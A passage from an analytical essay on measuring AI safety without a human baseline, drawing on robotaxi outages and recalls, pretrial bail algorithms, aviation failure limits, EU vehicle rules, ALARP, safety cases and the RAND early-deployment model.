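One remedy is to count dangerous events as well as crashes. In its response to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, argued that operators should have to report near misses, because these can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. It also wanted reports of passengers feeling trapped or harassed. But there is rarely a human baseline for such events. Nobody keeps a full record of how often people drive into closed lanes without crashing, for example, so a regulator that acts on near misses usually has to decide what is acceptable without comparing the AI with people.

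### One flaw in every car

Suppose a city has 10,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault on any given day. On average, one car a day will have a fault. But the average doesn't show whether the faults are independent, like punctures, or come from a flaw in software that all the cars share.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults per day | 1 | 1 |
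| Days with no faults | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more faults on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Variance | About 1 | About 10,000 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which equals the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. With the shared flaw, there are 10,000 faults on one day in 10,000 and none on the other days. The mean is therefore 1 fault a day, and the variance is 10,000² ÷ 10,000 − 1² = 9,999.

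Most real fleets are somewhere in between. If n cars each have a fault with probability p, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ, then

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In a large fleet, even a weak correlation greatly increases the variance. With ρ at only 0.01, the variance in this example is about 101, a hundred times what it would be if the faults were independent.

The variance matters because 10,000 faults on one day can do more harm than one fault a day for 10,000 days. A city can easily work around one stalled car, but 10,000 could block every route to a hospital, and there wouldn't be enough tow trucks to move them.

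A shared flaw is also hard to detect from a safety record. After three years, the fleet in the example would still have about a 90% chance of having had no faults, in which case a regulator comparing it with human drivers would see a perfect record.

In a fleet-wide failure on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars. Police said there were no injuries, according to GDN Online, so the outage would hardly affect a comparison of injury rates. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide (Gioino, *China stopped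 issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

A similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 began outside the cars, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of the city and put out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car can ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo said it received more of these requests than it could handle. The cars therefore shared a weakness, even if each one's software was working as designed, because they all depended on the same remote staff.

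*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the scale of the disruption. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The cars started moving again by themselves in 96% of cases, which leaves up to 64 that somebody had to retrieve. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, but it received 42 reports about driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

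To estimate the risk of another such failure, outsiders would need to know how many cars each remote worker supports. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give that ratio, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every car. After the construction-zone incidents in spring 2026, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's filing with the federal vehicle safety regulator, shows that within two weeks the new software had reached every car that could drive itself. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But a correction that doesn't work also fails in every car, and Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.

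The same filing suggests that these faults were far from independent. Five Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix on one day in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Clusters like these would have been very unlikely if the errors had been spread randomly over the fleet and the year.

A similar problem arises when a hospital wants a second opinion. If two radiologists each miss 20 of every 100 cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about four of the same cancers. Two copies of an AI that also misses 20 will miss the same 20. Real radiologists' mistakes overlap somewhat, since some cancers are hard for anyone to see, but comparing one AI with one radiologist wouldn't show how much a second opinion helps in each case.

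### Who bears the risk

An AI can make people safer on average while making one group less safe. Over the 271 million miles described earlier, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 predicted by its human benchmark. If, hypothetically, road workers were injured in ten of the predicted crashes and 20 of the actual ones, they would face twice the risk they face from human drivers, even though there would still be 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

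There is no evidence that this has happened. For pedestrians, the published figures suggest the opposite. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars have 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would, a larger reduction than for injury crashes as a whole. For cyclists, the independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had too few crashes to tell. Road workers are an even smaller group, so it could take years of driving to establish whether they are better or worse off.

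Regulators may therefore have to act on how the cars behave, as California did, before there are enough injuries to compare. Another example is the fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which allowed Waymo cars to stop for a school bus and then move off while its lights were still flashing. Injuries to children getting off school buses are too rare to have much effect on an average, but few people would accept a higher risk to these children in exchange for fewer rear-end crashes.

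Consent also matters. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi and gets a trip in return, while a road worker gets nothing from the cars going past. The service can also burden people who never use it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo accepted that emergency crews shouldn't be responsible for moving its stalled cars.

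Some losses make the statistics look better. If a tenth of pedestrians stopped walking because driverless cars frightened them, pedestrian injuries would probably fall, although nobody was driving more safely. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wants regulators to count this loss of walking as a harm, but it would appear as an improvement in the crash rate per mile driven.

In medicine too, an overall score can hide poor performance for one group. For example, doctors' X-ray grades explained little of Black patients' extra knee pain.

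Requiring an AI to be at least as safe as people for every group is hard to apply, because groups can be made as small as anyone likes and some will look worse by chance. If a regulator tested 20 groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Naming a few groups in advance makes more sense, chosen because they are especially vulnerable or didn't agree to the risk. It also matters whether a group is harmed or only benefits less than others. If robotaxis cut injuries to passengers by 90% and injuries to cyclists by 30%, the gains are unequal, but keeping human drivers would leave the cyclists worse off.

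### When the human decision hides the outcome

An evaluator can observe whether each car crashed, but bail decisions are harder to evaluate because they determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later finds out whether that person reoffended, but nobody finds out what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

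Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and nine of them reoffend. An algorithm would also release 70. Sixty are people the judge released, of whom six reoffended. The other ten are people the judge jailed, so their behaviour on release is unknown. If x of those ten would have reoffended, the algorithm's rate is

(6 + x) ÷ 70.

The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 6 in 70 (9%) to 16 in 70 (23%). The judge's rate is 9 in 70 (13%), so the algorithm is better if x is below three and worse if it is above. The court's records can't show which is true, however many defendants they cover.

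Using similar people to estimate how many of the ten jailed defendants would have reoffended can give the wrong answer, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a threat to a witness. Of the 60 defendants whom both the judge and the algorithm would release, 10% reoffended. At that rate, one of the ten would have reoffended, and the algorithm's releases would have led to 7 reoffenders, compared with 9 for the judge's. But if five of the ten would have reoffended, the algorithm's total would rise to 11, and the judge would have done better.

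Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of this problem by using differences between judges in New York City. Some judges release more defendants than others, and which judge hears a case is largely a matter of chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The method works roughly like this, with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 reoffend.
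2. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and ten reoffend.
3. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it considers most risky. Five of those ten had reoffended.
4. That leaves 80 released defendants, of whom seven reoffended, compared with the strict judge's ten.

The algorithm chooses whom to jail only from the people the lenient judge released, so every outcome the test needs is known. But the lenient judge has already jailed ten people, so the test shows how well an algorithm can add to a lenient judge's decisions, not how well it would do alone.

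Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. They then simulated a policy in which it ranked all the defendants. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to turn up in court, the risk that New York judges are supposed to consider. The simulated policy could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. But the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, so these larger figures are less certain than the comparison between judges.

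In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that scores defendants based on their age and criminal history. A separate formula turned the score into a recommendation either to require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released, or to release the defendant without payment. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected half of the cases.

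Random assignment lets researchers compare the judge's decisions with and without the score, even though many outcomes are hidden. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without payment. If the share who are released without payment and behave well is 3 percentage points higher in one group, the share from whom the judge demands unnecessary bail must be 3 points lower in that group. Researchers can work this out without knowing which people those are.

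The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it, but the share of wrong decisions didn't change significantly. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. An algorithm that would outperform judges therefore won't necessarily improve a court where judges still decide.

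No defendant in the trial had a case decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range is still informative because of where the judge and the score disagreed. These are the cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation:

| | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without payment | 510 | 195 |
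| Judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The score would have demanded bail from 195 people whom the judge released, and their behaviour is known. Only the 89 people in the lower left might have behaved in ways we can't know, because the judge demanded bail from them. New violent crime was recorded in about 5% of all the trial's cases. If 90% of the 195 committed none, the score would have demanded bail unnecessarily from about 175 of them and correctly from about 20. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89 of the others, the score would have made about 66 more mistakes than the judge (175 − 20 − 89).

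The full analysis reached the same conclusion. Relying on the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, and to significantly more mistakes about violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

The New York and Wisconsin findings conflict less than they appear to. Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on a very large set of cases and compared decisions at the same release rate. The Wisconsin score used nine simple factors, and cash bail was recommended in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. The main Wisconsin results also give equal weight to an unnecessary demand for bail and a missed crime. Someone who considered missed crimes much worse might prefer a harsher system, and Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a way to test how the ranking depends on these weights.

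### Is it a double standard?

A company whose AI beats the human average can reasonably object that people also drive into construction zones and judges also make mistakes that nobody sees, yet society lets them continue. If a regulator rejects an AI for faults it tolerates in people, people will keep doing the job and more people may get hurt.

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.2 more crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles than its cars do. Waymo's cars drive roughly 200 million miles a year, so if people drove those miles instead, there would be about 40 more such crashes a year. This estimate relies on Waymo's own benchmark and assumes that people would drive all of those miles.

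Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. If that means at least ten times safer, they would need 90% fewer crashes. Waymo would meet that standard for serious injuries, which it reportedly reduces by 95%, but not for all injuries, which it reportedly reduces by 82%. Holding back a service because it prevents only four-fifths of injuries seems unlikely to help anyone.

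California's ban is easier to defend because it is narrow. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so the state has kept most of the benefit that the crash record supports. The ban may lead to some injuries, since some passengers will drive themselves on the freeway instead, but Waymo's record on city streets is a poor guide to how many.

Whether the ban treats Waymo more harshly than a person depends on what counts as the driver. Eleven closed-lane incidents in six weeks among 4,488 separate drivers might not stand out. But if one person had been responsible for all eleven, few people would object to that person losing their licence, even if nobody had been hurt. Since the cars run much the same software, the single driver seems the closer comparison, at least until Waymo corrects the fault. By that reasoning, California treated the software much as it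 might treat a person.

A stricter standard for shared failures is also reasonable, because a human driver who makes a mistake doesn't cause thousands of others to make it on the same day. If a mass failure leads a government to halt expansion, as in China, people could go without the safety benefits for longer than if the company had expanded more slowly.

For bail, the objection concerns fairness as well as safety. If the New York simulation is roughly right, leaving bail decisions to judges alone means jailing many people who would have turned up for trial, a disproportionate number of them Black or Hispanic. An algorithm's mistakes are a weak reason to reject it if the judges make more. In Dane County, the same argument favours the judge, because following the score would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it.

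## What could replace the human as the yardstick?

California could bar Waymo from its freeways without knowing how often people drive into closed lanes, and regulators of aircraft, railways and medical devices have long judged machines without comparing them with people. Their methods could work for AI too, although the numbers they use often depend on assumptions or data about human performance.

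### Fixed limits on risk

Under the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, an airliner's systems have to fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the harm a failure would do. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these guideline limits:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
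| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

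10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

So this absolute limit is partly a frozen baseline, taken from the accident record of airliners with human pilots. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe, which is a better reason than the original arithmetic. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen.

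Assumptions about people can also make a limit easier to meet. If engineers expect the pilot to notice a fault and correct it, they can classify the fault as less severe. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down after a false sensor reading. Boeing expected too much of pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

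Limits like these suit parts that break at a measurable rate. A driverless car is more likely to hurt someone because its software misreads an unusual scene than because a part breaks, and nobody knows in advance how often the software will do that. The FAA relies on disciplined development procedures for aircraft systems too complex to test exhaustively, and those procedures are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

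Britain left a numerical target out of its draft principles for driverless vehicles, but the European Union has an indicative one. A footnote in Regulation 2022/1426 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers can use another measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change the footnote.

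At the American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an assumed average speed of 30 mph, 10 million hours of driving would cover 300 million miles and result in 3.6 deaths. The European limit is therefore more than three times as strict. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the American rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which would lower the 3.6 deaths to 3.3.

The conversion depends heavily on speed, giving 1.8 deaths at 15 mph and 7.2 at 60 mph. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the EU counts by the hour to avoid the influence of speed, but this favours slow vehicles. If two cars have the same death rate per mile and one drives at half the speed, it has half the deaths per hour, even though a passenger travelling ten miles runs the same risk in either.

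The European figure also began as a measure of human driving. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that the figure comes from total accident data and doesn't reflect how careful and competent drivers perform. The centre suggests that manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time, partly because the public is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles.

Proving that a fleet meets the limit is harder than setting it. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, by the 3 ÷ H rule. The EU's original scheme allowed up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, and 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to reach that total. Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 9 million hours at 30 mph, and the limit would allow 0.9 deaths over those hours. Its cars were in two fatal crashes in that time, but a fleet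 exactly at the limit would have two or more deaths about 23% of the time.

The JRC describes a shortcut that breaks the risk into parts. Suppose a death can happen only if two unrelated faults occur in the same hour. Each fault could then occur about once every 3,200 hours without exceeding the limit, because 3,200 squared is roughly 10 million, and testers could check each one with about 9,500 fault-free hours. The shortcut is only as reliable as the evidence that the faults are unrelated. If just one fault in 100 affects both parts at once, the true death rate is about 30 times the limit.

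### The system that came before

European railway engineers have a rule, originally French, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one it replaces. Because the rule applies to overall safety, a driverless metro may add a risk, such as doors closing on a passenger with no driver watching, if it removes a larger one, such as drivers missing signals. The rule works well for railways, which keep good accident records and whose new lines usually resemble old ones. It works less well when the old system was dangerous, and so is easy to match, or when nothing similar exists.

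Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Makers often don't need a clinical trial. That is sensible for a small update, but the older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and perhaps nobody tested any of them against the care patients would otherwise get.

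Performance can decline over a chain of such comparisons, just as it can when a hospital keeps replacing its system. If each device is allowed to find two fewer of every 100 cancers than the last, five steps could reduce the number found from 90 to 80, doubling the number missed.

Drift can also happen by chance, even when no loss is tolerated. If one device truly finds 88% of cancers and another finds 90%, researchers who test them on separate sets of 200 cancers will see the worse device score at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. Once it is on sale, the worse device can become the standard for the next one.

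Using earlier products as the yardstick can go wrong. The FDA cleared DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant as equivalent to earlier implants, but the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

Regulators can prevent drift by also comparing each new device with the original, or with a fixed minimum. Aviation has such a minimum. A manufacturer can support its case by pointing to a similar design that the FAA has already approved, but the limits on failure haven't changed since Concorde.

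It also matters which existing system the new one would replace. The European regulation refers to "comparable transport services", which for a driverless shuttle could mean a bus. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that cities should want something better than "safer than humans", and points to public transport. It cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. At that ratio, a robotaxi that cut its occupants' risk by 80% would still be twice as dangerous for them as public transport.

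This comparison is fair for a city deciding whether to pay for buses or invite robotaxis, but less useful for someone going home at 3 a.m. from a place with no buses. The tenfold figure also covers only people on board, not people the bus hits.

### One machine against another

Regulators can also compare an AI with what other machines can do. Manufacturers in the EU have to take the state of the art into account when they set their safety criteria, and parts of Regulation 2022/1426 already assume faster reactions than a person's. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated one must avoid a crash if the time to collision is above

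v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 seconds.

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the braking in metres per second squared, 0.1 is the delay in seconds before braking starts, and 0.15 allows for the brakes to build up. The first human driver model in UN Regulation 157 has a delay of 1.15 seconds, more than ten times as long.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the European formula gives 1.08 seconds, or a gap of about 11 metres, while the human model requires about 21 metres. These figures overstate the difference because the European calculation starts later, when the other vehicle is already 30 centimetres into the lane and has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

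A fixed requirement like this is easy to test but can reward worse driving. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the regulation requires the vehicle to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to under 6, a cut of at least 18 km/h, so it may have narrowly missed that standard (which doesn't apply in California). A car that approached at 40 km/h and hit the girl at 20 would have met the standard, despite hitting her more than twice as fast as Waymo's car did. Other parts of the regulation require vehicles to anticipate hazards but give no speeds.

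At very low speeds, regulators can simply require a car to hit nothing. The European Commission's new rules require cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h, to avoid colliding with anything that crosses or lies in their path.

After approval, the obvious comparison is with the previous version of the same software. Comparing crash rates is slow. By the formula in the first section, Waymo would need to drive more than 300 million miles with each version to detect a 20% rise in injury crashes, which would take over a year and a half per version at its present pace. The JRC describes a quicker method, which is to run the new version through recordings of whole trips and estimate the collisions it would have had. Engineers can also look for near misses. But the people in a recording can't respond to the new software. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the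 recorded car behind carries on as before and may appear to hit it.

An AI system's improvement over its previous version doesn't mean much if that version was bad. A comparison with the best system on the market is more demanding, and the standard rises as the technology improves. But a regulator that required every company to match the leader at once might leave the leader with no competitors.

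The comparison I would least like a buyer to skip is with a simple method that doesn't use AI.

Suppose nurses correctly predict whether a patient will return to hospital 70% of the time, an AI does so 78% of the time, and a three-question checklist does so 77% of the time. The AI beats the nurses by eight percentage points, but the hospital could gain seven of those by using the checklist instead.

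### Reducing risk until it costs too much

British safety law has a standard that doesn't depend on how well anybody else performs. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As a formula, a company must take a precaution unless

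cost > k × value of the harm it would prevent,

where k is greater than 1. The Hand formula for negligence is the same test with k equal to 1.

If a robotaxi company could add a sensor to its fleet for $12 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm, the Hand formula would let it leave the sensor out. If the harm is multiplied by k, the company has to fit the sensor when k is 3, because $12 million is less than $15 million, but not when k is 2. Courts haven't settled on a value for k, so companies and regulators can dispute what it should be.

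A fleet that already injures far fewer people than human drivers would still have to take every precaution that passes this test. That is the main attraction of ALARP for AI, since a machine can often be made much safer at little cost. On its own, however, the test would also allow a dangerous system that has no affordable remedy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds a limit on risk, and generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public.

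American aviation rules also combine the two approaches. Manufacturers must meet the limits on failure and eliminate significant hidden faults "to the extent practical".

But the company usually knows the costs better than the regulator does and has a reason to exaggerate them. A precaution can also do harm if it raises fares so much that passengers go back to driving their own, more dangerous cars.

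### Making the case for safety

The 2026 UN rules rely mainly on the safety case, which Sidley explains must argue that the manufacturer's vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. In the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explains that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management of safety, and monitoring once vehicles are in use.

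A small part of a safety case might deal with road workers. The manufacturer claims that its cars won't endanger people in closed lanes, and supports this with narrower claims:

1. The car recognises a closure before entering it, as tests with missing cones and unusual signs have shown.
2. If it enters by mistake, it stops or leaves safely, as track tests have shown.
3. The company learns of every such mistake within a day and corrects the cause, as its incident records show.

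An inspector can challenge each claim separately. In Waymo's case, the spring incidents would have disproved the claim that its cars recognised closures, and the autumn incidents would have disproved the claim that the company had fixed the cause.

A long safety case can be weaker than it looks, though. If it depends on ten unrelated claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The people who write a safety case also usually want the vehicle approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those responsible assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

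Authorities can demand more tests or audit the company, but "unreasonable risk" still needs a definition. A manufacturer may well define it by comparison with a careful human driver. If so, the safety case organises the evidence for a human baseline but does not replace that baseline.

### The cost of waiting

A regulator that refuses a system also makes a choice, and can ask what would happen without it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by two of the research institute's staff, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares letting Americans buy driverless cars that are slightly safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. These are two of its scenarios:

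| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of miles driven | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become. According to RAND's summary of the full study, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths in the long term, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths.

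The initial 10% advantage explains very little of this. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save 400 lives a year, compared with 18,000 once they are 90% safer and do half the driving. Early release is worth so much in the model mainly because it brings that later stage forward, as people adopt the cars faster and the cars improve by driving more miles.

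By the same arithmetic, a public backlash that delayed the later stage by five years would lead to 90,000 more deaths, as many as the early stage would prevent in 225 years. Kalra acknowledged this danger and thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle developer, and said this had no influence on the work.

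Neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies have instead run their own fleets in selected cities. Waymo was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Its cars drive roughly 200 million miles a year, which is only about one mile for every 16,500 that Americans drive.

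Waymo's record weakens one assumption behind early release, that a company must sell millions of mediocre cars to build good ones. Its cars reached an estimated 82% reduction in injury crashes with a fleet of a few thousand. For cars that are already this good, the argument against delay is now stronger, because holding them back immediately loses a large benefit.

Human drivers have improved too. In RAND's early scenario, growing traffic would have led to more deaths without driverless cars. Deaths did rise for a while, but NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that they had fallen for 16 quarters in a row, to 0.99 per 100 million miles, by the first quarter of 2026. If that continues, driverless cars have fewer deaths left to prevent. Backlash is also no longer hypothetical, since China stopped issuing permits after the Wuhan outage.

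### From a pilot's eyes to a measured distance

Drones raised a similar problem for aviation. American flight rules require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them, but don't specify a distance, so pilots use their judgement. A large drone has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft, so engineers had to decide what its sensors and software should achieve.

They could have built a model of an attentive pilot, as carmakers did with drivers. Instead they defined "well clear" in numbers. Under a 2017 standard from RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, a large drone is too close to another aircraft when three things are true at once:

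- their heights differ by less than 450 feet
- they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally
- they are about 35 seconds or less from doing so.

If two aircraft at the same height approach head-on at 400 feet per second, the drone has to act before they are about 15,000 feet apart, or nearly 3 miles. Researchers chose the numbers behind this distance partly by simulating encounters to see how often aircraft that came this close went on to a near collision. They also wanted to avoid setting off the collision alarms in airliners. The distance at which a human pilot would have spotted the other aircraft was not the deciding factor.

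This worked because the pilot's duty was narrow and the sky is mostly empty. A car can't keep 4,000 feet from everyone, and the right distance from a cyclist depends on the speed, the road and what the cyclist is doing. But regulators could set similar rules for some parts of careful driving. For example, they could require a car passing a school at drop-off time to be able to stop before reaching the nearest spot where a child could emerge from behind a parked vehicle. An inspector could check that from the car's recordings, without deciding how fast a careful person would have driven.

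### Matching the yardstick to the decision

None of these yardsticks suits every purpose. For example, a safety case is useful before a system has much of a record, but an insurer can't use it to set a premium. The table gives the most suitable alternatives to a human baseline for approval, fault, monitoring and pricing.

| Decision | Suitable yardstick | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
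| Approval | A safety case, with a ceiling on risk and a duty to take practicable precautions | Officials can examine it before the system has a long record | Someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable |
| Fault | A safer design that the maker could have used, or strict liability | The court doesn't have to imagine a person in the machine's place | Proving a safer design takes costly experts, and strict liability can penalise a safer system |
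| Monitoring | The previous version, plus fixed limits on dangerous events | It can reveal a bad update before many people are hurt | Comparing versions won't reveal a flaw they share |
| Pricing | The system's own claims record for insurance, or its sale price for a tax | Both use money that somebody paid | New systems have few claims, and a tax on the price shrinks as AI gets cheaper |
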